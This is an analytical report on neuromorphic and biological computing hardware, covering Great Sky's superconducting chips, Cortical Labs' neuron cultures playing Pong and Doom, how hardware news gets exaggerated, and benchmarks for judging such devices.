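The demonstration is a real advance for superconducting electronics. In 2020, the best experiment with neurons made from Josephson junctions had connected two neurons, and in 2022 researchers had built the components of a SOEN but no complete neuron. The demonstration four years later used a complete network to process data from a real machine.

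### From a thousand parameters to a trillion

Great Sky's chips are still very small. In May 2026 Shainline described three that the company had designed over the past year. The first classified images, the second recognised more than a million spoken words a minute, and the third was a reprogrammable chip with 1,008 configurable parameters. The simplest program for recognising handwritten digits, a single layer that connects 784 pixels to ten outputs, has 7,850 parameters.

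The October chip may be the third of these or a later one. Great Sky called it the company's largest so far but did not give its parameter count. The next chip's network will be ten times larger, so it will have about 10,000 parameters if the October chip has about 1,000. Great Sky scheduled the demonstration for December 2026, but ExecutiveGov reports that the team expects it in early 2027.

Shainline's roadmap goes much further:

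| Stage | Parameters | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip described in May 2026 | 1,008 | | |
| Linked chips, in about three years | 100 million | 99,000-fold | 16.6 |
| One 30-centimetre wafer | 40 billion | 400-fold | 8.6 |
| Several linked wafers | 1 trillion | 25-fold | 4.6 |

The number of parameters has to grow about a billionfold, or double 30 times. At one doubling every two years, the traditional pace of the chip industry, this would take 60 years. Great Sky hopes to achieve the first 16.6 doublings in about three years, or roughly one every two months.

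The plan is less far-fetched than that rate makes it seem, because most of the growth would come from building larger systems, not from shrinking the components. Printing features as small as 100 nanometres would fit over 100 times as many parameters into the same area. Linking many chips would have to supply most of the remaining factor of 1,000.

The company has several reasons to expect this to work. Superconducting circuits give off little heat, so engineers can stack them in layers and let liquid helium carry the heat away. Factories could make the circuits with equipment that was standard in 2005, which costs far less to use than the latest. The same faint pulses of light can travel across a chip, between wafers or along an optical fibre. Suitable refrigerators are already on sale, and Shainline prices one that could cool a system with 10 trillion parameters at about $6 million.

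However, Shainline's estimate of what fits on a wafer has grown quickly. The 2020 formula gives a million neurons with 1,000 connections each, or a billion connections. In March 2026 he assumed 10 billion synapses per wafer, and in May he wrote of 40 billion parameters. If each parameter is the strength of one connection, the latest figure would need about 38 layers of waveguides under the formula, up from six. Closer spacing or fewer connections per neuron would reduce that number. The small optical network his team described in 2020 used two layers.

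Other difficulties grow with size. Primavera and Shainline note in *Considerations for neuromorphic supercomputing in semiconducting and superconducting optoelectronic hardware* (2021) that superconducting circuits work at voltages too low to drive light sources easily. Engineers would also have to supply current to superconducting devices on an unprecedented scale, using manufacturing methods less mature than those for silicon. A chip with 1,008 parameters can't show whether engineers have solved these problems for a chip with billions.

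Even the 100-million-parameter system would be smaller than the language model that ran on 24 Loihi 2 chips. Great Sky has a sensible use for it in scanning videos uploaded to social media, since many models that do this now have between one million and 100 million parameters. A trillion parameters would match the scale of large language models, but the human brain has 100 to 1,000 times as many synapses.

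### Measured and projected performance

Great Sky's most striking figures are for machines it has not yet built. *Intelligence requires its own hardware*, on the company's website, presents them beside performance figures for today's hardware and describes them all as derived from experimental data and published research.

| Figure | Status |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 million small images per second | Reported for the first chip |
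| Over a million spoken words per minute | Reported for the second chip |
| One million plasma samples per second | Demonstrated in October 2026 |
| 60 million video frames per second | Projected |
| Language-model tokens at 1/300 of the cost on GPUs | Projected |
| Video analysis at a millionth of the cost | Projected |
| A trillion-parameter system for about $30 million | Projected |

Great Sky's March 2026 launch announcement gave the figure of 60 million frames in the present tense. Jones (2026), in *AI bubble driving interest in chip alternatives*, reported the claim that the company can process video over a million times faster than standard GPUs. Jones also quoted Shainline as saying that customers could "use less power than a house", though Shainline may have meant a small system. Eleven days later, Shainline calculated in *SOENs in Space* that a trillion-parameter SOEN would need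 about 320 kilowatts, roughly as much as 250 American homes.

About half of that power would run the refrigerator, and the other half would run conventional electronics that decode the video and feed it in. By Shainline's figures, a GPU system with a trillion parameters uses about 300 kilowatts, so the SOEN would save energy only by processing video much faster. The website's figure of 192 joules for a ten-minute video seems to come from the same calculation. At 60 frames per second, the video has 36,000 frames, which the projected system would process in 0.6 milliseconds. Running at 320 kilowatts for that long uses 192 joules.

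Shainline assumes that neurons fire a million times a second on average, so at 60 million frames per second a typical neuron would fire only once every 60 frames. A network might still detect important changes in a video with so little activity per frame, but Great Sky has not reported training one to do so at this scale.

The projected saving on language models matters more for forecasts of superintelligence. If the cost-effectiveness of conventional chips keeps growing by 49% a year, it will take about 14 years to rise 300-fold. Great Sky's comparison covers GPUs only through 2027, and its roadmap puts trillion-parameter systems after 2029. If GPUs improve at that rate for three more years before such a system arrives, the advantage would fall to about 90-fold, which is still very large. The saving would apply to running trained models, so AI companies could afford to run many more copies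 or let each one work on a problem for much longer. Shainline also expects mature SOENs to speed up training, but he has not published a comparable estimate for the cost of training a leading model.

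## Living neurons grown on chips

Engineers who imitate neurons have to decide which of a neuron's features matter. Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, avoids that decision by growing cultures of living neurons on chips. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not exclude such cultures, and human brains show that neurons can support general intelligence. So far, the company's cultures have played two video games badly and steered a robot dog across a simple map.

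### How a computer exchanges signals with living cells

The company makes human neurons from donated blood or skin. Technicians turn the donor's cells into stem cells, which can become many other types of cell, and then treat them so they develop into neurons like those in the cortex. The neurons grow on an electrode array, a grid of tiny metal contacts, and connect to one another without guidance. A small electrical pulse through a contact makes nearby neurons more likely to fire. The same contact can also detect the neurons' own pulses.

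According to *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026), each of the company's CL1 computers holds about 800,000 neurons and has 60 usable electrodes. Software sets the strength, frequency and duration of the pulses, and receives the time and electrode of each detected spike. With only about one electrode for every 13,000 neurons, the computer does not detect most of the culture's activity.

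Backpropagation doesn't work on a living culture, because nobody can set the strengths of its connections or even measure most of them. Researchers can only choose what stimulation the cells receive after each response and rely on the cells to change their own connections.

### DishBrain and the game of Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, tested this approach with a simplified version of Pong, in which a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Their system, DishBrain, used about 800,000 human or mouse cells, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip*. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's height by which electrode was active, and its distance by the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second. Software compared the activity in two other parts of the culture and moved the paddle up or down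 accordingly.

After a hit, all the electrodes delivered the same brief burst of pulses. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of random pulses, and the ball restarted in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues based this feedback on the free energy principle, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, a co-author of the study, that living systems act to keep surprise low. The surprise of an event with probability p is −ln p, the same formula as for a language model's loss on a token. An event with a probability of 90% has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of about 4.6. If the theory is right, the cells should come to avoid activity that leads to random pulses, and so learn to hit the ball.

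The researchers analysed 399 sessions of 20 minutes, including 239 in which mouse or human cells played the game. In 80 control sessions the chip contained only nutrient fluid, in 42 the cells moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and in 38 random noise moved the paddle. Only the cultures that received information and feedback played better in the last 15 minutes than in the first five. The human cultures started out worse than the chips without cells and finished slightly better than the mouse cultures. The 239 sessions came from just 20 cultures, so they were not all independent tests.

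The improvement was small. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* gives approximate figures from the paper:

| Measure | Without learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average hits per rally | 0.7 to 0.9 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Rallies without a single hit | 50% to 55% | 48% to 50% |
| Long rallies | 4% to 10% | 10% to 12% |

If the chance h of hitting the ball is the same each time, the average rally has h ÷ (1 − h) hits. An average of 0.8 then means the cells hit 44% of balls, and an average of 1.05 means they hit 51%, so they learned to return about seven more balls in every hundred. A program that only moves the paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it would probably return nearly every ball.

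A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual pulses. Others received no stimulation for the same length of time after a hit or miss, and for a third group the ball bounced back after a miss. Only the cultures with the usual pulses improved significantly during a session, which is good evidence that feedback affected the cells' behaviour. But these cultures' performance late in the session did not rise over the three days of testing, so there was no sign that they built on what they learned the day before.

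The reason the feedback worked is less clear. The cells' activity became less orderly after random pulses, as the theory predicted, but even less orderly after silence, which isn't random. Takuya Isomura, a neuroscientist at Japan's RIKEN institute, told Scientific American that the cells might have been responding to some other aspect of the signals. A simpler possibility is that random pulses disrupt the pattern of connections that led to a miss, while a hit leaves the successful pattern alone.

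### The dispute over sentience

Kagan and colleagues described the cultures as sentient, which they defined as "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They also suggested that a general form of biological intelligence might arrive before AGI, because living systems are efficient and have been shaped by evolution. Thirty researchers objected to the claim that a single layer of neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They also wrote that Kagan's paper had provoked a widespread and legitimate negative reaction among scientists.

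The original team replied in the same issue of *Neuron* with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that they had used the word in a technical sense, as the literature on the free energy principle uses "surprise" and "belief". They pointed out that researchers have published at least 71 definitions of intelligence, many of which agree with their usage. They acknowledged leaving out some relevant earlier work and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

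The definition is clear but very easy to meet. Adaptive noise-cancelling headphones would arguably meet it, and few newspaper readers would call them sentient. The argument also has little bearing on what the cells can do. Tara Spires-Jones of the University of Edinburgh, who was not involved in the work, called the experiment robust and interesting in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022), but described the results as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". Returning slightly more balls in Pong would count for almost nothing under the tests of general intelligence that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed.

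### What played Doom

Cortical Labs turned DishBrain into a product, the CL1. *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (Jacobs) describes a sealed chamber with a life-support system that controls the cells' temperature and gases and filters out waste. The company shipped the first 115 units in 2025. In February 2026 it released a video of a CL1 with about 200,000 neurons playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game set in three-dimensional corridors.

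Sean Cole, an independent researcher, wrote the software. It works in a loop, which the project's documentation, DOOM Neuron, describes:

1. An artificial neural network called the encoder receives information about the game, such as the player's health and the positions of enemies and walls. It chooses the frequency and strength of the pulses.
2. The CL1 delivers the pulses to the neurons and counts the spikes that follow.
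3. A second program, the decoder, converts the spike counts into actions, such as turning left or firing.
4. A standard learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the encoder and decoder so that choices that led to kills or survival become more likely. The neurons receive extra pulses as their own feedback.

Everything except the second step and the delivery of feedback runs on a conventional computer. Buntz (2026) reports in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* that Cole noted in the code for the CL1 that the device "performs NO computation". The note describes how Cole divided the software between machines, so the CL1 was not running the game or the learning algorithm. The cells could still do something useful between receiving a pulse and producing a spike.

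The neurons received much less direct information about the game in Doom than in Pong, where each sensory electrode had a fixed meaning. In Doom, the encoder determined what the pulses meant and could learn which ones tended to produce which actions. Cognitive Wonderland compares the cells to a faulty game controller, with eight buttons on the algorithm's side that trigger seven actions in the game.

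The whole system played Doom better than a player acting at random, according to Smithsonian magazine. But it died often, and the company compared it to a beginner who had never seen a computer. Conventional neural networks were already playing Doom from the screen image in 2016.

### Whether the cells or the software learned

Cole knew that the software might learn to play without the cells. Buntz quotes a warning in the project's notes that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it starts choosing actions itself instead of translating the cells' activity. To prevent this, the version in the video used the simplest possible decoder, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the spike counts, with no offset. Cole also added control modes that replace the spike counts with zeros or random numbers. According to DOOM Neuron, the system learned nothing in either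 mode.

These controls are weaker evidence than they appear. If every spike count is zero, every score is zero whatever the weights are, so the system could not have learned. Replacing the counts with random numbers also cuts the connection between the game and the decoder. Both results confirm that information passed through the cells, but they would be the same if the cells only relayed signals, as a cable does.

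Better tests would hold parts of the system fixed or replace the cells with something that cannot learn:

| Test | What it could show | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace spikes with zeros or random numbers | Whether information passes through the cells | No learning |
| Stop the encoder from learning | Whether the cells or decoder learn | Reward still rose, no figures given |
| Stop both encoder and decoder from learning | Whether the cells learn | None |
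| Connect the algorithm to the game without cells | Whether the cells help | Cells helped, no figures given |
| Replace the cells with a fixed electronic circuit | Whether living cells add anything a simple circuit would not | None |

The documentation presents the frozen encoder as proof that the neurons learned, but it doesn't mention freezing the decoder, which could have produced the improvement if it was still adjusting its weights. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the combined system outperformed the algorithm alone. Cognitive Wonderland found no published evidence of this and says the algorithm would probably play better without the cells. Since nobody has published scores for the two versions, the demonstration provides little evidence either way.

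Even if the cells helped, they might have done so without learning. In reservoir computing, a fixed network turns simple signals into complicated patterns, and only a small output layer learns to interpret them. Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri* reports that Sasitharan Balasubramaniam's laboratory at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln uses CL1s this way. The laboratory found that the cells combine signals in complex ways and briefly retain earlier ones, as a reservoir must. It then trained a system to play Mario Kart, and the training took minutes instead of days.

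In an unpublished follow-up, the same system could still play Mario Kart after learning other tasks. The cells may not have stored the skill, because with reservoir computing, a conventional computer can save a separate output layer for each task. The cells would then only need to keep responding to the same signals in much the same way. If the cells did store the skill, the result would be important, because AI models often lose old knowledge when they learn continuously.

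### Linked cultures and a robot dog

In October 2026, Cortical Labs presented HIVE, a system that links 15 CL1s because living cultures vary from day to day. New Atlas' *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* reports that in the first of two preliminary tests, linking seven units raised accuracy at recognising symbols from about 80% to 99%.

Ordinary voting could explain most of that gain. If seven units each choose the right one of two symbols 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. With more than two symbols, the wrong votes would often be split, which could raise accuracy further. Averaging seven networks also reduced AlexNet's error rate, and researchers did not treat that improvement as evidence that the networks had formed a collective mind.

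In the second test, HIVE guided a character through a grid to a target. The best single CL1 scored about 40% of the maximum, several units voting on each move scored about 70%, and units with specialised roles scored about 80%. A deep Q-network (DQN), a conventional program, scored 32%. DQN dates from 2013 and usually needs a lot of practice, and a short program that always stepped towards the target would probably score close to the maximum. The comparison was also between a team of cultures and a single DQN, and it would have been fairer to let several DQNs vote.

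Cultures may still learn more than such programs from the same small amount of experience. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compared DishBrain's recordings with several deep-learning algorithms and found that the cultures did better when both had the same amount of practice. This is the most promising result for the field, because today's AI needs far more examples than people do. Learning from little experience is less useful for a game, since a computer can play thousands of rounds in the time a culture takes to play one. It would matter more for a robot, whose practice in the real world can't be sped up.

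Cortical Labs has begun to explore using living neurons to direct a robot dog. *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) reports that the cells directed the robot to a target on a simple map. Brett Kagan, the company's co-founder, presents the cells as a way to decide where a robot should go, and says that conventional robots already walk and run well. The demonstration therefore tested navigation, in a much simpler setting than those robot vacuum cleaners handle every day.

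Training the cells takes a lot of work. In a related study with Honda's European research institute, cells guided a character around a virtual grid while researchers tried almost 1,300 combinations of signals over more than 4,000 hours of interaction. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026) explains that a conventional optimisation program chose the settings and tested each on several cultures at once, because individual cultures vary so much. With that many attempts, the best score is probably due partly to luck. Testing the best settings again on fresh cultures would show how much.

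### The Singapore rack and three-dimensional cultures

In August 2026 Cortical Labs, the National University of Singapore and the data-centre company DayOne unveiled a rack of 20 CL1s. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) puts the total at 16 million neurons, about as many as a frog has. A human brain has about 5,400 times as many. The rack may hold only 4 million, because TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* gives around 200,000 neurons per unit.

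The 20 cultures also have no living connections between them, so the rack is not equivalent to one brain of either size. IO+ found no published benchmarks for comparing the rack's performance with a conventional server's. DayOne plans to expand the project to as many as 1,000 units. At 800,000 neurons each, 1,000 units would hold about 1% as many neurons as a human brain, divided among 1,000 separate dishes.

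Other researchers are trying to make cultures more like brains by growing them in three dimensions. A device from Princeton University contains one such culture, with about 70,000 neurons, roughly half as many as a fruit fly has. Brain organoids are small balls of tissue grown from stem cells, and computing with them is known as organoid intelligence. Organoids reproduce some of the variety of cells and the spatial organisation of a developing brain, which a flat layer lacks (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025, *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*).

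In February 2026 one team reported training organoids, clumps of mouse brain cells, to balance a pole on a moving cart, a harder task than Pong. A reader who works in the field commented on Cognitive Wonderland's article that this team separated the training from the task, which reduces the risk that the training pulses produce the balancing. But organoids have no working blood supply, so cells more than a few tenths of a millimetre below the surface run short of oxygen. Growing a large organoid with a living core would require artificial blood vessels or something similar.

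Some advocates expect living neurons to be powerful even in small numbers. Kagan argues that a transistor has only two states, while a neuron has at least three quantities that change and affect one another. Patel and colleagues cite a study in which an artificial network needed five to eight hidden layers to imitate a single neuron. This is a good reason not to treat a living neuron as equal to one unit in a language model, but it also shows that a digital computer can imitate the neuron with more computation. Patel and colleagues, who include two Cortical Labs researchers, write that neuromorphic hardware currently outperforms living cells in scalability and robustness.

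### The 20-watt argument

The main commercial case for living neurons is that they use little energy. Feng Guo, who works on organoid computing at Indiana University, told Scientific American that the brain runs on 20 watts and that silicon would need at least a million times as much for similar computing power. That is at least 20 megawatts, enough to run about 29,000 H100s, which together could perform around 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ operations a second is probably enough to match a brain. One H100 reaches that speed on 700 watts, 35 times the brain's power. Guo's ratio could be right only if the brain does much more computation than Carlsmith thought likely.

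A culture on a chip is also far less efficient than a brain. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, reports that each CL1 uses about 25 watts:

- CL1: 25 watts ÷ 800,000 neurons ≈ 31 microwatts per neuron
- Brain: 20 watts ÷ 86 billion neurons ≈ 0.00023 microwatts per neuron

The CL1 uses about 130,000 times as much power per neuron as the human brain. At that rate, the brain's 86 billion neurons would use 2.7 megawatts. The CL1's cells probably need less than a thousandth of a watt, and the rest of the power runs the life support and electronics. Hon Weng Chong, then the chief executive of Cortical Labs, said that the system uses less energy than a handheld calculator, according to TechSpot. That could be true only of the cells, because the whole machine uses 25 watts.

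Larger cultures could share the same pumps and heaters, so the power per neuron should fall if researchers can grow them. But low power use matters only relative to the work done. A full rack of CL1s uses 800 to 1,000 watts, and Stan points out that an AI rack can use over 100 kilowatts. However, the AI rack can serve a large language model to many users, while no one has published a measure of the CL1 rack's output. The small Nvidia computer that generated text in the Loihi 2 comparison used under 20 watts, which is less than a single CL1 uses.

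### Six months of life

The company says its neurons survive for up to six months. RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, reports that technicians in Singapore feed them sugar, micronutrients and substances that control acidity every three days. Six months is about 4,400 hours, little more than the total hours of interaction in the Honda study, which divided them among many cultures. A person takes years to acquire an adult's abilities, and Cotra's forecast based on a human lifetime allowed 32 years. If cultures learn roughly as fast as people, they will have to live much longer than six months to acquire comparable abilities.

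When a culture of neurons dies, whatever it has learned is lost. A technician can copy the software and the pulse settings, but cannot use 60 electrodes to measure the strengths of the connections among 800,000 neurons, and no known method can reproduce those connections in another dish. Each replacement culture must learn from scratch and may respond differently to the same training.

This is a smaller problem for medical research, which Chong has called the real goal. Scientists can compare how healthy and diseased neurons perform in a game and test whether a drug helps, and they need fresh cells for each experiment anyway. It is a serious problem for a general-purpose computer. An AI company can train one language model and run a million copies of it, but to use a million trained cultures, it would have to train each one separately and repeat the training at least twice a year.

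## How reports get from a working chip to general intelligence

Most of the devices described so far perform as their makers' measurements show. The doubtful step comes when a company, university or news outlet concludes that the device brings general intelligence closer. Popular accounts usually base that conclusion on the device's resemblance to the brain, its number of neurons, its speed or energy use on one task, or plans for a larger version. Each argument depends on a premise that writers seldom state.

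### Resemblance and neuron counts

The argument from resemblance goes like this:

1. The human brain is generally intelligent.
2. The new device works like part of the brain in some respect.
3. That respect helps to explain why the brain is intelligent.
4. So machines built from such devices are more likely to become generally intelligent.

Experiments on the device can support the claim that it works like part of the brain, but they don't show that the shared feature has anything to do with intelligence. USC's artificial neuron moves ions when it fires, as living neurons do, but jellyfish neurons also move ions, so this feature can't by itself explain why people are more intelligent than jellyfish.

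General capability doesn't seem to require a close resemblance to the brain either. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems are nothing like artificial neural networks. Yet these networks, running on GPUs, can do far more kinds of tasks than any brain-like chip.

The brain is still a good source of ideas. In *The brain as a blueprint*, Etter (2025) credits deep learning's success partly to features borrowed from biology, such as the layered organisation of the visual system. He also describes a long history of failed attempts to copy the brain, which people tend to forget because the successes are more famous. A design's resemblance to the brain is therefore a reason to try it, but only testing can show whether the resemblance helps.

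The argument from neuron counts holds only if an artificial neuron is as capable as a living one, has as many connections and has learned as much. Intel's Hala Point fails to meet at least the last two conditions. Intel compared the machine's capacity to that of an owl's brain, which can guide the owl to mice in near darkness, but used random noise as the input for its efficiency test.

### The synapse that beat the brain

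In January 2018, researchers at NIST described a superconducting synapse whose strength depends on how tiny magnetic clusters inside it line up. NIST reported that it can fire a billion times a second, while a nerve cell fires about 50 times. IEEE Spectrum wrote that it appeared to be at least 100 times more energy-efficient than human synapses. Reardon (2018) wrote in *Nature*, under the title *Artificial neurons compute faster than the human brain*, that superconducting chips modelled on neurons can process information faster and more efficiently than the brain. The technology site Singularity Hub then reported that brain-like chips now beat the human brain.

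That conclusion follows only if a system with faster parts always outperforms one with slower parts. By that reasoning, any laptop already outperforms the brain, because its processor runs at a few billion cycles a second. NIST had measured a synapse, and claimed in its headline only that the device "May Be Missing Piece for 'Artificial Brains'". Reardon also warned that many hurdles remained before commercial use.

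Two years later, researchers were still testing such synapses one at a time, according to *Synaptic weighting in single flux quantum neuromorphic computing*. Factories could then fit about a million of the necessary junctions on a square centimetre. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, so even with one junction per synapse, an artificial brain would cover about a hectare. The hundredfold energy advantage is also uncertain. If that figure leaves out refrigeration, the advantage disappears, because Shainline puts the practical energy needed for cooling at about 385 joules per joule of heat.

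Speed on a complete task is better evidence than the speed of one part, but it may not carry over to other tasks. For example, Peking University's brain-mapping chip gets much of its speed from a method that would not help a language model.

### Plans for a larger version

Companies often argue that a small device works, that a larger one would be much more capable, and that they can build the larger one. The claim about capability usually has the least support. Developers of language models could plan bigger training runs with some confidence because they had scaling laws fitted to hundreds of models. Makers of new hardware often have results at only one or two sizes, too few to show a trend.

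Even a modest increase in size can have unexpected results. When Abreu and colleagues went from one Loihi 2 chip to 24, the energy per token was about seven times their estimate. Great Sky's plan requires about 30 doublings in the number of parameters, and a plan with that many steps can be unlikely to succeed even if each step looks easy. If each doubling had a 95% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of completing all 30 would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The real steps are not independent, since one good method of linking chips could provide many doublings at once.

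### An AGI "architecture" without a chip

Some reports sound like hardware news but cover other kinds of research. Live Science's *Novel Chinese computing architecture 'inspired by human brain' can lead to AGI* is about *Network model with internal complexity bridges artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a mathematical model of a neural network. The paper's abstract doesn't mention a chip.

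He et al. built a network from detailed Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and proved that it can match the behaviour and performance of a larger network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They call this a "small model with internal complexity", in contrast to today's large models, which have many simple units.

Using fewer neurons doesn't necessarily save computation. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich estimated in 2004 that simulating a millisecond of activity takes about 5 operations for an integrate-and-fire neuron and 1,200 for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron. On an ordinary computer, a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron would save computation only if it replaced more than about 240 integrate-and-fire neurons. A chip whose physics followed the equations directly might avoid this extra computation, but someone would have to build and test one to find out.

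The claims grew stronger as the story spread. The study's abstract refers to "more general model problems" and doesn't mention AGI. Xinhua's *Chinese Scientists Establish Brain-Inspired Network Model to Bridge AI, Neuroscience* (2024), which the Chinese Academy of Sciences put on its website, says the team used its approach "to achieve general intelligence". Live Science's article says the scientists hope their work will one day lead to AGI, but its headline says the work can do so. The South China Morning Post added that, according to industry experts, the findings could encourage work on computing without silicon chips. Li Guoqi, one of the study's leaders, later helped develop the SpikingBrain language models, whose neurons are simpler than integrate-and-fire ones.

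### Where exaggeration enters

Researchers who study health news have traced many exaggerations to universities, though readers often blame journalists for such claims. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it was stronger than the one in the paper. In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015.

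| Exaggeration | Sample | Share of press releases | News stories, if the release exaggerated | News stories, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal or cell research applied to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

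The link between exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in news held up in the later sample for causal claims and animal research, but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues think their definition of exaggerated advice may explain this, because it includes even a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate if the paper didn't give one. The results for animal research are the most relevant to chips, because exaggeration there involves applying a finding from a simpler system to a more complex one.

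Neither study proves that press releases cause exaggerated news, because some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, therefore ran a randomised trial with nine UK press offices. They randomly chose some of 312 press releases and suggested more accurate claims, an explicit statement about cause and effect, or both. They then examined 2,257 news stories.

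Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had tried to correct the claims, and in 52% otherwise. The effect was small partly because press offices could reject the suggestions and many of the other releases were already accurate. When Adams and colleagues compared releases by their final wording, the figures were 60% and 32%, but this comparison was no longer randomized. The trial is therefore modest evidence that better press releases lead to better news.

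Universities didn't seem to lose publicity by being accurate. In the trial, 55% of press releases received coverage whether or not the researchers had tried to correct their claims. Sumner and colleagues also found no significant benefit from exaggerating, although Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. Press offices can also become more accurate. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found fewer exaggerated causal claims in press releases after the original study appeared.

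All of this research is about health, so the percentages may not apply to computer hardware, but comparing the paper, press release and news is still useful. USC's announcement mentioned AGI although the researchers' own summary did not, while Taichi's paper already had the term in its title. Tsinghua's press release would not count as exaggerated for using the term under Sumner and colleagues' method, because it repeated the paper's claim. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) argues that researchers share responsibility for AI hype, which it defines as claims without support from experiments or rigorous theory. Checking a news story about AI hardware against the paper may not be enough, because the paper itself may contain the hype.

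### Tests between a demonstration and general capability

A reader can also ask how far a device has got. The following tests are roughly in order of difficulty:

1. **Standard benchmark:** The device performs a task that other machines have done under the same rules, and its makers publish the score.
2. **Strong baseline:** It beats the best conventional chip and program for that task.
3. **Whole system:** It still wins when the measurements include cooling, lasers, data conversion and any computer that it needs.
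4. **Training at scale:** It can train a large network as well as run one.
5. **Current language model:** It runs one at a competitive speed, cost and accuracy.
6. **Many tasks:** It brings gains across many different kinds of task.

Brain-like chips long lacked a standard benchmark. *The neurobench framework for benchmarking neuromorphic computing algorithms and systems* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2025) introduced one, with about 100 contributors from universities and companies. NeuroBench tests algorithms on ordinary computers and measures complete hardware systems. The hardware tests cover only two tasks for now, and the designers left experimental devices such as memristors for later versions.

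In one hardware task, a system identifies whether a one-second recording comes from an airport, a street, a bus or a park. Xylo, a neuromorphic chip from the company SynSense, was right 79.9% of the time, and a small Arduino computer 79.6%. Xylo took 84 milliseconds to the Arduino's 45, but used about a thirty-third of the energy, not counting what each uses when idle. This is a clear success for hearing aids and other small devices, although the measurements covered only the chip for Xylo and the whole board for the Arduino.

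The other task is an optimisation problem, finding the largest set of points in a network with no direct links between them. Loihi 2 used about a thirty-seventh of the power of a desktop processor. When given 10 milliseconds or less, it could handle problems four times as large as the desktop processor could, but the desktop processor found better solutions when given 10 seconds or more. Yik and colleagues did not include a GPU in either hardware comparison.

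The result of a comparison can depend on the baseline. Vowles (2018), in *Computer hardware originally designed for 3D games could hold the key*, reports that two researchers at the University of Sussex simulated part of a rat's brain on ordinary GPUs faster and with less energy than anyone had before. Neuromorphic machines are built to simulate neurons, so this task should have favoured them. For language models, Abreu and colleagues compared Loihi 2 with a Jetson that used 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the Jetson would have fetched half as much weight data, which might cancel most of Loihi 2's twofold energy advantage.

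A chip's energy advantage can also shrink when the whole system is measured. *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports that SpiNNaker2, the successor to Manchester's machine, used 0.3 to 0.8 millijoules to run a simulation. Conventional processors needed 2.1 to 2.6 joules, and a GPU needed 15 to 18 joules. But exchanging data with the SpiNNaker2 chip took 10 to 100 times as much energy as it did with the other processors, which reduced its overall advantage.

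Researchers can guard against flattering comparisons by measuring energy in a way that favors the conventional chip. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), a study of a roundworm's nervous system, counts all of Loihi 2's energy but subtracts the conventional computer's idle power. Comparing unlike devices, such as a photonic chip and a molecular one, is harder. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) recommends common tasks and clear statements of what each energy figure includes, because rigorous comparison is impossible without them.

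The later tests relate more directly to superintelligence. A chip meant only for running trained models doesn't need to pass the training test. The table applies the tests to the main devices.

| Hardware | Largest task so far | First test not yet passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Training and running the leading AI models | None |
| Loihi 2 | Generating text with a 370-million-parameter model | Strong baseline: the rival chip ran a different model with 16-bit numbers |
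| Darwin Monkey | Running a DeepSeek language model | Standard benchmark: no published scores |
| USC's artificial neuron | Firing as single neurons; only a simulated network recognised speech | Standard benchmark on the hardware |
| Peking University's memristor chip | Reconstructing the surface of a brain | Strong baseline: specialised chips did only the basic calculation |
| Northwestern's memtransistor | Responding to pulses; only a simulated network checked heartbeats | Standard benchmark on the hardware |
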